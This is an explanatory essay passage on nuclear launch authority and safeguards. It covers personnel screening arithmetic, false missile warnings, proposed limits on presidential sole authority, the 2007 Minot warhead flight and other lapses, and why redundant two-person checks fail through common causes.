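When *p* is tiny, false alarms outnumber correct detections. Even if the screening wrongly removed only a tenth as many safe people, it would still remove about 500 of them to catch the same nine. Anyone who vets staff for rare disloyalty, as some AI laboratories do, has the same problem.

Screening works much better for a common problem. If 27 percent of the force uses drugs, as in the 1980 survey, a test with the same accuracy flags 24,300 users and 3,650 others, so 87 percent of those it flags are users. The program is therefore much better suited to finding impaired people than saboteurs. Abrams himself thought that a single person running amok at the controls mattered far less than the many whose psychological problems made them less efficient and reliable. One personality test he recommended had identified rule breakers in the Army, who are numerous, but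 that does not show that it could pick out the rare person who would try to set off a weapon.

It may still be worth removing 5,000 safe people to catch nine dangerous ones. Nobody has a right to handle nuclear weapons, and one deliberate detonation would be far worse than having to retrain several thousand technicians. But stricter screening gives people more reason to hide their problems. If fear of removal led about half of those nine to conceal the warning signs, the screening would catch only four or five of the ten dangerous people, and the commander would still remove about 5,000 safe ones.

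Initial screening also cannot find problems that have not yet appeared. Two researchers who studied Navy cases in 1963 reported that the most potentially dangerous situations had involved people who showed no sign of psychiatric disturbance when first assigned to sensitive duties. Continuous observation is meant to catch problems that develop later, but it depends on colleagues noticing a change and being willing to report it.

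A second person reduces the risk much more than screening alone. In the invented force, one person in 10,000 is dangerous before screening. Someone who passes screening and works alone still has about a one-in-95,000 chance of being dangerous, but if commanders pair unscreened people at random, the chance that both are dangerous is about one in 110 million. The calculation assumes that dangerous people do not seek each other out and that the safe member of a pair stops a wrong act.

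## The decision to launch: one leader, little time and false warnings

The president of the United States needs no certification under the Personnel Reliability Program and can order a nuclear strike without anyone's agreement, a power the Congressional Research Service calls sole authority. The president may ask military leaders for advice, but they must transmit and carry out the order, and neither they nor Congress can overrule it. The two-person rule and the launch votes therefore apply only to the people who carry out an order.

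General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described his role in a launch in a September 2021 memorandum to Congress. He was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. He would join a conference to authenticate the president's order and make sure that the president understood what it would do. An adviser in that position can slow the president down only by persuading him. Officers may refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal.

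### How one person came to decide

The American president did not always have sole authority to order a nuclear attack. Secretary of War Henry Stimson formally approved the order to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and President Truman agreed to it only informally. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States also needed Britain's consent before using the bomb against another country.

*Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from President and the Bomb, dates the president's sole authority over nuclear use to August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, reported that he could have another bomb ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, replied that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped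 the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

For the next three years, no written policy covered who could order the use of the bomb. In May 1948 Army Secretary Kenneth Royall pointed out that the Joint Chiefs might use it on their own initiative, and asked who had the authority to order it. The State Department answered that the question had never officially come before it. That September a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, left the decision to the president. In 1950 the White House claimed that only the president could authorize use "by law", but no statute gave the president that exclusive power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*, the power still rests largely on policy tradition, although people often cite the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

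Sole presidential authority was itself a check on the military. Truman suspected that the armed forces would treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon, so he took the decision to use it away from them. This protected the country against a rash general, but it assumed that the president would be more cautious.

### Authority given in advance

If only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, an enemy who killed him and his successors, or cut them off from the forces, would leave nobody able to lawfully order a reply. In March 1956 a new national security policy allowed the president to authorize nuclear use in advance, a practice called predelegation. In 1957 Eisenhower issued instructions that let certain commanders use the weapons in specified circumstances if they could not reach him.

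Daniel Ellsberg, who studied Pacific forces for RAND, later described how advance authority to use nuclear weapons worked there. Admiral Harry Felt, the Pacific commander, regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day. He gave similar authority to officers below him, whose ships and bases also lost contact with Hawaii. Ordinary radio trouble could therefore satisfy one of the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and an officer would have had to judge the others alone. The decision was still legally the president's, as President and the Bomb notes, but he had made it before any crisis began.

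Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place, and Johnson approved a similar version in 1964. Some plans went further. Until October 1968, one called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, even a conventional one, and regardless of who carried it out. Johnson changed the plan to a limited response against the country responsible. The earlier plan took effect only if the president was dead or missing, so nobody with the authority to correct it would have been available during the attack.

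The government did not officially confirm predelegation until 1998. Ellsberg found the secrecy perverse, since an enemy unaware of predelegation might think that killing the president would prevent retaliation. But officials had a reason to keep quiet, because they had always told the public that only the president could start a nuclear war.

### Major Hering's question

In late 1973 Major Harold Hering was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to become a Minuteman launch officer. He had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and expected a promotion. During the course he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. A match with his sealed authenticator would show that the order came through the right channel, but not that the person who gave it was sane.

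The Air Force took Hering out of training. He asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable leadership qualities. At his hearing, it argued that a launch officer did not need to know whether an order was lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being", and that an officer's commission obliged him to do right by the nation whatever his orders. The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975. He became a truck driver and later a counselor.

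General Russell Dougherty, who headed the Strategic Air Command, said Hering had always attached conditions to his promise to turn the key. Hering said he had always been willing to obey and only wanted to hear about the checks on the president, which he assumed existed.

If Dougherty was right, the Air Force had good reason to keep Hering out of a launch capsule. A crew with about two minutes to act and no way to observe the president could only guess whether he was sane, and an enemy might hope that some crews would guess wrong. But this argument supports putting the check higher up, among people who can see the president, and the Air Force could not identify one there either.

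### Countries where several leaders decide

Other countries divide the decision. Under arrangements India announced in January 2003, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorize nuclear use. An Executive Council under the national security adviser gives it information and carries out its directions. The announcement did not explain how the Political Council reaches a decision, or whether the prime minister could go ahead if the other members objected. The cabinet also approved alternate chains of command for retaliation but did not describe them.

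China requires the agreement of both the Communist Party's Politburo and its Central Military Commission before its forces go on alert or use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping leads both, which makes the second approval a weaker check than it might be. In Russia, two of the three holders of the nuclear briefcases probably have to act together to begin a first strike. The decision rests with the prime minister in Britain and the president in France.

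India and China can leave a launch decision to a committee more easily than the United States can, because both have declared that they will not use nuclear weapons first (India makes an exception for a major chemical or biological attack). A government that plans to absorb a strike before retaliating has time to convene a council. American plans have long included the option of launching before enemy warheads land. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast takes about half that. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, once the time needed to detect the attack and send the order is subtracted.

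A committee is also no protection if all its members receive the same false report.

### Three false warnings

On the morning of November 9, 1979, screens at the North American air defense headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, at the Pentagon's command center and at its backup in Maryland. Interceptors took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Officers then took about six minutes to check the data coming directly from the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles. The screens had shown data from a test scenario that had got into the live warning system.

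If the attack had been real, about 24 minutes would have remained before missiles from Russian territory landed, and perhaps nine before the first submarine missiles did. The duty staffs of four command centers had seen the warning, but all of them were looking at the output of one computer system, so the new information came from the sensors and not from the extra staff.

In the middle of the night on June 3, 1980, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and then more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared and then showed missiles from Soviet territory, and the Pentagon's display soon showed an attack as well. This time the command centers disagreed. The headquarters in Colorado, which received the sensor data first, reported no launches. A cheap computer chip had failed in the equipment that passed messages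 from Colorado to the other centers, and it was putting twos in place of zeros in the missile count. Press reports at the time said that officers needed about three minutes to recognize the error, which would have left about 12 minutes before a submarine missile arrived. The fault recurred three days later.

One of these warnings nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, who worked for Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, recounted that a military aide woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski, alone and convinced that the United States had to strike back, was about a minute from telephoning Carter when the aide called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates placed this in November 1979, but that warning came on a weekday morning. The June 1980 warning fits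 the hour better, and numbers made of twos and zeros fit the broken chip.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had even less information. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, he was the senior officer on duty at the Soviet satellite warning center south of Moscow when the computer reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Others in the bunker saw the alarm too, but Petrov had to tell his superiors whether it was genuine. The operators watching the satellite's images could see no missile. Ground radars could have provided an independent check, but only many minutes later, once a missile had risen above their horizon.

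By most accounts Petrov reported a false alarm within about five minutes, with some 25 minutes of flight time left. He later told interviewers that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust the new satellite system. He also said he had thought the odds were about even. Radar later showed no missiles, and investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

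Popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war probably overstate the effect of his decision. Soviet commanders normally waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before ordering retaliation, so if he had wrongly reported an attack, the leadership would have been alarmed but would not necessarily have launched. Still, he spared his superiors a decision that they might have made badly, at a time when relations with Washington were very poor and three weeks after Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner.

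A second, independent sensor can greatly change the estimated chance that a warning is real, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that false warnings occur 1,000 times as often as real surprise attacks, so a single warning has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of being real. Suppose also that the second system detects 99 percent of real attacks and repeats the first system's false warnings only one time in 1,000. If it also reports missiles, the chance that the attack is real rises to about one in two, and if it reports nothing, the chance falls to about one in 100,000.

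These figures change in a crisis. If false warnings are only ten times as common as real attacks, matching reports from two systems mean a 99 percent chance that the attack is real. A second officer who looks at the first system's screen does not change the probability in either case, unless he notices, as Petrov did, that the reported attack makes no sense.

### Proposals for a second voice

Most proposals to change sole authority concern first use, when the United States has not suffered a nuclear attack and the president has more time. In 1972 Senator William Fulbright proposed that the president should need Congress's approval or a declaration of war. Betts and Waxman's 2017 proposal would have required the defense secretary to confirm an order's source and the attorney general to certify that it was lawful.

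Two bills before the Congress that began in January 2025 follow these two approaches. Senator Edward Markey's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would forbid spending federal money on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized such a strike. An attack would count as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had first confirmed to the president that a nuclear strike on the United States or an ally had taken place. The 2017 version left that finding to the president, according to *Legislation Limiting the President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* (Mulligan, 2017), a legal memorandum for Congress.

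Representative Scott Peters's *Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would require less. No more than seven days before a first strike, the defense secretary would have to certify to five congressional leaders that the president's decision was "valid and legal", but the leaders would have no vote. The secretary would not have to agree that the strike was wise. The president could dismiss a secretary who refused to sign, although that would take time and alert more people to the dispute. Elissa Slotkin's earlier bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2022) would have required only that the secretary notify Congress before carrying out an order without a declaration of war.

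The two 2025 bills treat a false warning differently. Peters's bill exempts cases where American warning systems have detected a missile on course for the United States or an ally. The systems appeared to have done so on November 9, 1979, so his bill would not have required a second signature for a strike based on test data. Under a strict reading of Markey's bill, a launch on warning alone would need an act of Congress, because missiles still in flight have not yet struck anything. That would rule out a mistaken launch of this kind, but it would also remove the option to launch promptly, which American planners have wanted to keep.

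The war with Iran has revived the argument. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, warn that President Trump shows many of the psychological traits that might lead a leader to use nuclear weapons unwisely. They are asking Hering's question about a particular president. Congressman Peters (2026) also cites the attack on Iran in *Nuclear war shouldn’t come down to just one person*, but his bill would bind every president, which is better than basing a law on a judgment about one man's mind.

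### Delay, the Constitution and deterrence

Peters concedes that any limit on sole authority trades speed for restraint. He argues that his bill would cause little delay, because the president would almost certainly be able to reach the defense secretary in a crisis. That is plausible for a first strike, which a president would normally discuss with the secretary anyway. But a vote of Congress would take days and would probably be public, and an enemy who saw the strike coming might attack first.

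The constitutional objection is harder to settle. Mulligan says courts would probably apply a test from a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills. Under that test, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized his action. It is weakest when a statute forbids the action, and he then prevails only if the Constitution gives him that power exclusively. Supporters of the bills point out that Congress declares war, makes rules for the armed forces and controls their money. Opponents say that the choice of weapon is a battlefield decision for the commander in chief. His claim is stronger when he is answering an attack, since the Supreme Court held during the Civil War that a president must resist force without waiting for Congress.

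Both 2025 bills leave some room for retaliation, which makes them easier to defend legally than a general ban. Peters's bill has a weakness, though, because it makes the commander in chief's order depend on a subordinate's signature. Judges have often declined to rule on wartime disputes between Congress and the president, so it may stay unclear whether such a law is valid until a president ignores it.

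The third objection is that the bills would weaken deterrence. Neither bill would stop the United States from answering a nuclear attack that had already landed, so an enemy planning one would gain little from them. But some allies rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first against an enemy who does them extreme damage by non-nuclear means, and a required vote would make that threat less believable. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Dumbacher cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority, but she thinks the bills are unlikely to advance in the current political climate and notes that few members of Congress have signed on.

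Another group of proposals would give the president more time. Under one, he would order retaliation while an attack was under way but tell the military to wait until a set hour to carry it out. Dumbacher doubts that the military would accept this, because enemies and allies might not believe that the strike would follow. The president may already choose to "ride out" an attack and reply with the forces that survive, chiefly the submarines. He loses nothing by waiting if the warning is false, but if it is real, he may lose the land-based missiles still in their silos. He would have to accept that risk within the same few minutes, probably before he could be sure whether the warning was real.

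## When the checks failed in practice

Most proposals to limit the president's authority would add a signature to a launch order. A signature helps only if the signer has checked what he is certifying, and people who handle nuclear weapons have sometimes failed to check. On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana with six nuclear warheads under one wing. For about 36 hours, no one in the Air Force, including the crew, knew the warheads were on the plane.

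### From Minot to Barksdale

The Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot to Barksdale. Technicians at Minot first replaced each nuclear warhead with an inert payload. A B-52 then carried 12 missiles at a time, six under each wing on a rack called a pylon. The Air Force expected flying them to take eight months, instead of 24 by road, and to save $1.6 million.

*Commander Directed Report of Investigation* traced the error to the munitions squadron's schedule. Major General Raaberg, who led the Air Force's inquiry, interviewed more than 70 witnesses. A supervisor had replaced one of the two pylons due to fly with another that needed maintenance sooner, and technicians had removed the warheads from the replacement. But the slides that the handlers worked from still listed the original pylon, whose six missiles all had live warheads.

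The people involved then missed at least eight chances to catch the mistake:

1. On August 22 and 23, supervisors went over the next week's schedule. The listed pylon had never been through the bay where technicians remove warheads, but nobody noticed. The supervisors relied on slides made by a very junior airman, and they hurried through the second meeting because a power outage was due.
2. On the morning of August 29, the first two people to enter the storage shelter had to shine a flashlight through a small window on every missile and read the label on its payload before anyone did other work. The shelter held five pylons and had been open for only 22 minutes when the armed one left. Raaberg concluded that nobody could have done a full check in that time.
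3. The tow driver also had to verify the payload before hooking up the trailer, and he did not.
4. Pylons ready for the flight carried paper signs reading "TAC FERRY PACKAGE". The other pylon had its signs and the armed one had none, although the same team moved both that morning.
5. While the team was at the shelters, a supervisor telephoned the chief of the maintenance bay to confirm which pylons were moving. She told him that the armed one had not been prepared. He found a schedule that supported her, but the team's chief said it was the wrong schedule. A whiteboard, which another supervisor had filled in from notes on the faulty slides, agreed with the team's chief. The supervisor let the move go ahead and never called her back.
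6. The control room that approves movements had software showing that the armed pylon still held warheads. The controller did not look, and his supervisor said he had never trained the controllers to do so.
7. The aircraft's crew chief signed for the missiles without checking their payloads.
8. On the morning of August 30, the bomber's radar navigator had to check all 12 missiles. The navigator checked one, on the pylon with inert payloads.

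The radar navigator would have had an even chance of finding a warhead by checking one missile at random. A second navigator should also have checked, but the Barksdale squadron had sent a minimum crew without one.

Other reviewers counted the failures differently. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counts four missed checks of the payload itself in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008): at the shelter, before towing, by the crew chief and by the aircrew. Spencer, Ludin and Nelson (2012), in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the Air Force, count six mistakes, including the faulty schedule and the missing signs. They write that the crew chief had no training in nuclear weapons and that no technical order required him to check missiles he believed to be inert. The Board reads the rules more strictly, but on either reading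 his signature did not confirm what was in the missiles.

The people who spent seven hours attaching the pylons to the bomber are not on the list because they had no duty to check the payload. According to Spencer and colleagues, someone had removed a safety check from the loading crew's checklist within the previous ten years.

The B-52 landed at Barksdale at 11:23 a.m. and stood there for most of the day. According to the U.S. Air Force's published timeline, a crew began to unload it at 7:20 p.m., and handlers identified the warheads shortly after 8:37. They did so by looking through the windows on the missiles before towing them away, a check that the Minot team had skipped.

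The flight was unlikely to lead to a nuclear explosion. The bomber's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, and they never switched on the missiles' power. But in an emergency they could have dropped the missiles or a whole pylon to lighten the aircraft, without knowing the weapons were nuclear.

### Why nobody looked

The handlers believed the missiles were inert, so they skipped the payload check that was meant to confirm it. The Defense Science Board found nothing in the directives or checklists that relaxed the procedure for missiles thought to be inert.

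It also found that crews had been simplifying their work for years without proper review. To save time, they hooked up trailers while colleagues were still checking missiles, though a full check of a shelter should have taken about 45 minutes. Minot had once marked inert pylons with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 it used sheets of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring people to compare serial numbers and sign a form each time they handed over a bomber weapon, though it still required this for land-based missile warheads. Some crews did not think the instruction to "verify" a payload meant they had to look at it.

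The radar navigator said the Barksdale squadron had trained its navigators to do only a spot check, and some members agreed that this had become normal. The school that trained new B-52 crews had cut its nuclear instruction to a three-hour computer course and one session in a simulator. Nobody on the crew that flew the warheads had ever touched a real missile of this kind.

Personnel screening was not designed to catch this kind of failure. All 77 people who took drug tests afterward tested negative, and Raaberg described no disloyalty. He summed up the supervisors' failure as "too much trust and no verification". But there had been a warning in June 2007, two months before the flight, when a two-person crew that included a sergeant from the handling team failed a surprise test of the same check.

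Regular inspections gave little warning. Minot's bomber wing had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996 and failed one, in 2003. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, half of the Air Force's nuclear units failed inspections that year, even though they knew the inspectors were coming. Raaberg wrote that most units put an "A Team" in front of the inspectors and kept a "B Team" out of sight when they could.

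Raaberg also thought that each base could have caught the other's mistake. Minot trained its aircrews to check every missile before a ferry flight, and Barksdale's maintenance staff all worked from one reliable schedule. But the flight combined Minot's poor scheduling with an ill-prepared Barksdale aircrew. If either base had handled both the scheduling and the flying, someone would probably have noticed the warheads.

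The Air Force relieved three colonels of their commands, two of whom had held them only since June. Randolph's *Air Force releases B-52 munitions transfer investigation results* quotes a general calling this an "isolated event" and saying the weapons were "never unsecured". But according to the Air Force's own timeline, security was in place only after the Barksdale crew found the warheads. The event was isolated in that a count of the whole stockpile found no other discrepancies, but its causes were not, since other crews interviewed by the Defense Science Board were confused about the same rules.

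The Board blamed a long decline in attention to nuclear weapons after the Cold War. The Strategic Air Command closed in 1992, and by 2007 the most senior people working mainly on nuclear matters in several headquarters were colonels, where they had once been generals. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* objects that a later task force went beyond fixing the problems and promoted nuclear weapons. The broader explanation calls for some caution because it suits people who want a larger nuclear mission, but the Board's evidence about skipped checks and paper signs does not depend on it.

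### Helicopter batteries for Taiwan

In 2006 a Defense Department warehouse in Utah sent Taiwan four classified nose sections for Minuteman missiles instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered. The sections contained no nuclear warheads. Several procedures should have kept them out of an ordinary warehouse, and Spencer and colleagues describe how each one failed.

An Air Force base in Wyoming had shipped the sections to Utah in an improperly marked container. The warehouse staff were supposed to open it, check the contents against the papers inside and return a receipt. They did none of these things, and nobody in Wyoming asked about the missing receipt. When the bar code on the container would not scan, the staff arbitrarily chose an identification number, which was the one for a helicopter battery, and shelved the container under that label.

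Taiwan noticed the error in January 2007, but the American government acknowledged it only after repeated requests and 14 months. The Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff later had to resign.

### Malmstrom, October 1962

In October 1962, the Air Force bypassed safeguards at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana because it thought war might be close, unlike at Minot, where people skipped checks because they thought the missiles were harmless. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes how the Air Force hurried its first Minuteman missiles onto alert at Malmstrom during the Cuban missile crisis. Only one of the two control centers needed for a launch was ready, so people at the base improvised a way for that center to launch missiles alone.

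This removed the protection the Fletcher committee had asked for a year earlier, when it decided that two people were not enough for Minuteman. No other crew could withhold its vote or inhibit a launch. The two officers in the capsule were the main remaining check on each other, and former launch officers have said that one person could have defeated the two-key rule.

No missile launched. The Air Force had a reason to hurry, since a larger force might help deter an attack. But it gained only a handful of missiles when it already had hundreds of bombers on alert. It also accepted a greater risk of an unauthorized launch in the weeks when one would have been most likely to start a war.

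Mistakes in ordinary maintenance can weaken the same protection. In October 2010, a badly installed circuit card cut launch crews in Wyoming off from 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly an hour, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Public discussion focused on whether the missiles could still have been launched in a war, but Blair, the former launch officer, was more concerned that the crews could not have detected or canceled an unauthorized launch during that time.

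### The launch officers' examinations

Minuteman launch officers take proficiency examinations every month. In January 2014, the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom had been cheating on them. *A year later* (Lowther, 2015) explains that agents investigating synthetic drugs in the Air Force had found test material on airmen's cell phones. Lowther was on the team that then looked into the missile force.

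The number of officers implicated rose from 34 in January (Garamone, *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe*) to 100 by late March (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Malmstrom cheating investigation wraps up*). Investigators could not substantiate nine of the allegations, which left 91 officers, all lieutenants and captains, at a base with roughly 190 launch officers. *ICBM Force Leaders Removed From Command in Cheating Scandal* (Jacobson, 2014) gives a lower figure, 79, for those who had cheated or had known and kept quiet. *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (PBS, 2014) reports that four officers handled much of the exchange of answers.

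Several checks should have stopped the cheating. The exams checked whether officers knew their procedures, any officer who received answers could have reported the sender, and commanders could have asked how so many people were scoring so well. Instead, the answers spread among officers who depended on each other underground. If 91 of the 190 officers were implicated and the Air Force paired them at random, both members would have been implicated in almost one crew in four. The real share was probably higher, because friends are more likely to trade answers and to work together.

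The implicated officers may have known the material, since someone who can pass an exam may still cheat to get a perfect score. But their scores no longer showed who needed more training, and the head of Strategic Command ordered the entire land-based missile force to take a new test within days.

The inquiry blamed the commanders for much of this. According to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, the inquiry found that none of them had taken part in the cheating or known about its specific forms. But they had demanded high scores while tacitly accepting that people bent the rules. A young officer could see an honest mistake on a test as more dangerous than a copied answer. The Air Force removed nine commanders and let the head of the wing resign.

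Less than a year earlier, the Defense Science Board had reviewed the Air Force's nuclear units again. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bottom Line* quotes the Board as finding them "thoroughly professional, disciplined, committed to the mission". The Board also noted improvements since 2010, including better inspections. But outside reviewers who rely partly on a unit's records are unlikely to notice that its officers share test answers.

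### Who noticed

At Minot, a tow team wanted to finish a familiar job, and at Malmstrom, launch officers wanted perfect scores. In both places a shortcut became normal within a group, so colleagues who were supposed to check one another accepted it. In the crisis of 1962, by contrast, the people who bypassed the safeguards knew what they were giving up.

The errors that came to light were caught by outsiders: handlers at another base, a foreign customer and drug investigators. Barksdale's handlers expected inert missiles, just as the team at Minot did, but they still followed the checklist.

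Nobody knows how many similar errors went unnoticed. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, argues that the known close calls are only a minimum, because the people involved have strong reasons to hide them and some may never realize how close they came. The Air Force did not plan to announce the Minot flight, and an internal report said that it anticipated no press interest. The public learned of the flight because service members told the *Military Times*.

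Many of Raaberg's recommendations called for more training, clearer schedules and stricter supervision, which would help until new shortcuts developed. Others depended less on what the handlers believed. He wanted live and inert missiles kept in separate shelters, so that a team sent to the wrong pylon would still find an inert one. He also wanted every missile leaving the storage area checked with a radiation detector, which would have picked up the warheads at Minot even though everyone there was sure they had been removed.

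## Why a second person catches some errors and misses others

A second check is less useful the more often it fails for the same reason as the first. The handlers at Minot all worked from the same faulty slides, so another handler would have added much less protection than a radiation detector.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

If a technician gets a dangerous step wrong with probability *p*, and a colleague gets it wrong equally often and independently, both get it wrong with probability *p*². If each errs one time in 1,000, both err one time in a million.

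Now suppose that a share *b* of each person's failures comes from a common cause, such as an error in the manual, that makes both fail at once. This happens with probability *bp*. Each person's other failures have probability (1 − *b*)*p* and coincide only by chance, so the probability that both people fail is about

*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)².

If *b* is 0.05, meaning that one failure in 20 has a common cause, the first term is 50 in a million and the second is about 0.9 in a million. The pair therefore fails about 51 times in a million, about 50 times as often as it would if the two people's errors were independent. A third person, equally careful and exposed to the same common cause, would reduce the figure only to 50. Halving *b* would reduce the pair's figure to 26.

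These numbers are illustrative because no public source gives *p* or *b* for a nuclear crew. Elise Rowan, in a chapter of Ahn, Davydov and colleagues (2015), *Nuclear Scholars Initiative*, warns that some links between failures may appear only when a severe shock hits the system. If so, estimates of *b* based on calm years would be too low.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, distinguishes failures that share an external cause from cascading failures, in which one failure causes another. The formula covers the first kind. Cascades can be worse because every added component can start one.

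### Can more guards mean less security?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials hurried to put more guards around nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) warned in the *Risk Analysis* article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire because of common-cause failure, shirking and overconfidence.

Sagan illustrates common-cause failure with aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. A spare engine keeps the plane flying if another one stops, but it can catch fire and destroy the others. Sagan assumed that 40 percent of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine fails once in 1,000 flights (an invented rate), a single-engine aircraft crashes once in 1,000 flights. With two engines the rate falls to about 0.8 in 1,000, but with three it rises to 1.2. Sagan reports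 that Boeing used a similar analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

Each added guard might be an insider working for the attackers, just as an added engine might catch fire. This objection applies less to launch keys, because a second launch officer can refuse to launch but cannot launch alone.

People may shirk because, unlike engines, they know about each other and can leave work to their colleagues. In Sagan's numerical example, one guard alone is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points.

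Bunn's reply to Sagan, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), showed how much this result depends on the assumption. Bunn kept the same starting point but had each new guard reduce the others' effectiveness by either 15 or 5 percent of its current level. The table gives the results for all three versions, counting the force as successful if at least one guard succeeds.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard (Sagan) | Each loses 15 percent (Bunn) | Each loses 5 percent (Bunn) |
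|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard improves security in every model, including Sagan's. The models give different results for the third and later guards, so Sagan's argument is a weak objection to a rule that requires two people. A pair would do worse than one guard only if having a partner cut each guard's effectiveness from 75 percent to below 50 percent.

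Sagan's third reason is that people who trust a backup take bigger risks. He blames this for the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Managers at the company that made its booster rockets first wanted to postpone the launch because cold could stiffen the rubber ring sealing a joint. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second ring. The cold stiffened both rings. Other accounts blame pressure to launch or a culture that had learned to accept small defects. One manager's recollection that "the secondary O-ring would seat" supports Sagan's explanation, though those factors could have contributed too. In 1961, the Air Force made a similar argument against posting officers beside every missile silo.

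Defenders of layered safety accept that these effects exist but dispute their size. Yellman thinks Sagan overemphasized the pitfalls. Bunn points out that extra people can make each person more effective. Some guards at American power plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, but a larger force might stand and fight. A site also needs enough staff to put two people on every critical task. One traitor could be decisive among five defenders facing three attackers, but probably not among 20.

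*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation of a guard force. When the force could include infiltrators, adding guards eventually made security worse, and shirking added to the damage. Overconfidence did no harm by itself but left the force more exposed to an infiltrator. The result depends on the assumption that the organization keeps hiring guards without getting better at supervising them. The simulation therefore shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but not that real guard forces have reached the point where another guard does harm.

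In 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The second pilot was supposed to identify the helicopters independently, but he could not see them clearly and reported only that there were two, which sounded like confirmation. In *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, another reply to Sagan, Carroll (2004) writes that each pilot assumed the other had identified the helicopters correctly.

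### What hospitals have measured

No controlled test of the two-person rule on nuclear weapons is public, but hospitals have studied a similar practice. Before a nurse gives certain drugs, a second nurse checks the patient, the drug and the dose.

An early comparison found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one, according to *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, a survey study. That is 29 percent fewer errors, or about one fewer per 1,160 doses, and the researchers doubted that so small a gain mattered to patients. If 2.98 per 1,000 is *p* and 2.12 per 1,000 is the rate at which both nurses fail, the formula gives a *b* of about 0.7, meaning the second nurse apparently missed about seven errors in ten. This estimate is rough, because a nurse can also make an error after the check and the difference in rates may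 be partly chance. Still, it is far above the 0.05 in the earlier illustration.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) helps explain why a second nurse might miss so much. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. They distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the first nurse tells the second something that may influence the result, such as the dose she has worked out. The nurses almost always did the required checks, but rarely independently. Errors were no less frequent or serious with primed checks than when a nurse worked alone.

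Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If the benefit was as small as in the early comparison, a hospital would need about 124 hours of checking to prevent one error.

Optional checks had better results. Westbrook and colleagues found that errors were less likely and less serious when nurses asked for a second check that the rules did not require. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, so her colleague checks more carefully. Since the nurses decided when to ask, it is unclear how much of the difference came from the checks and how much from the habits of careful nurses.

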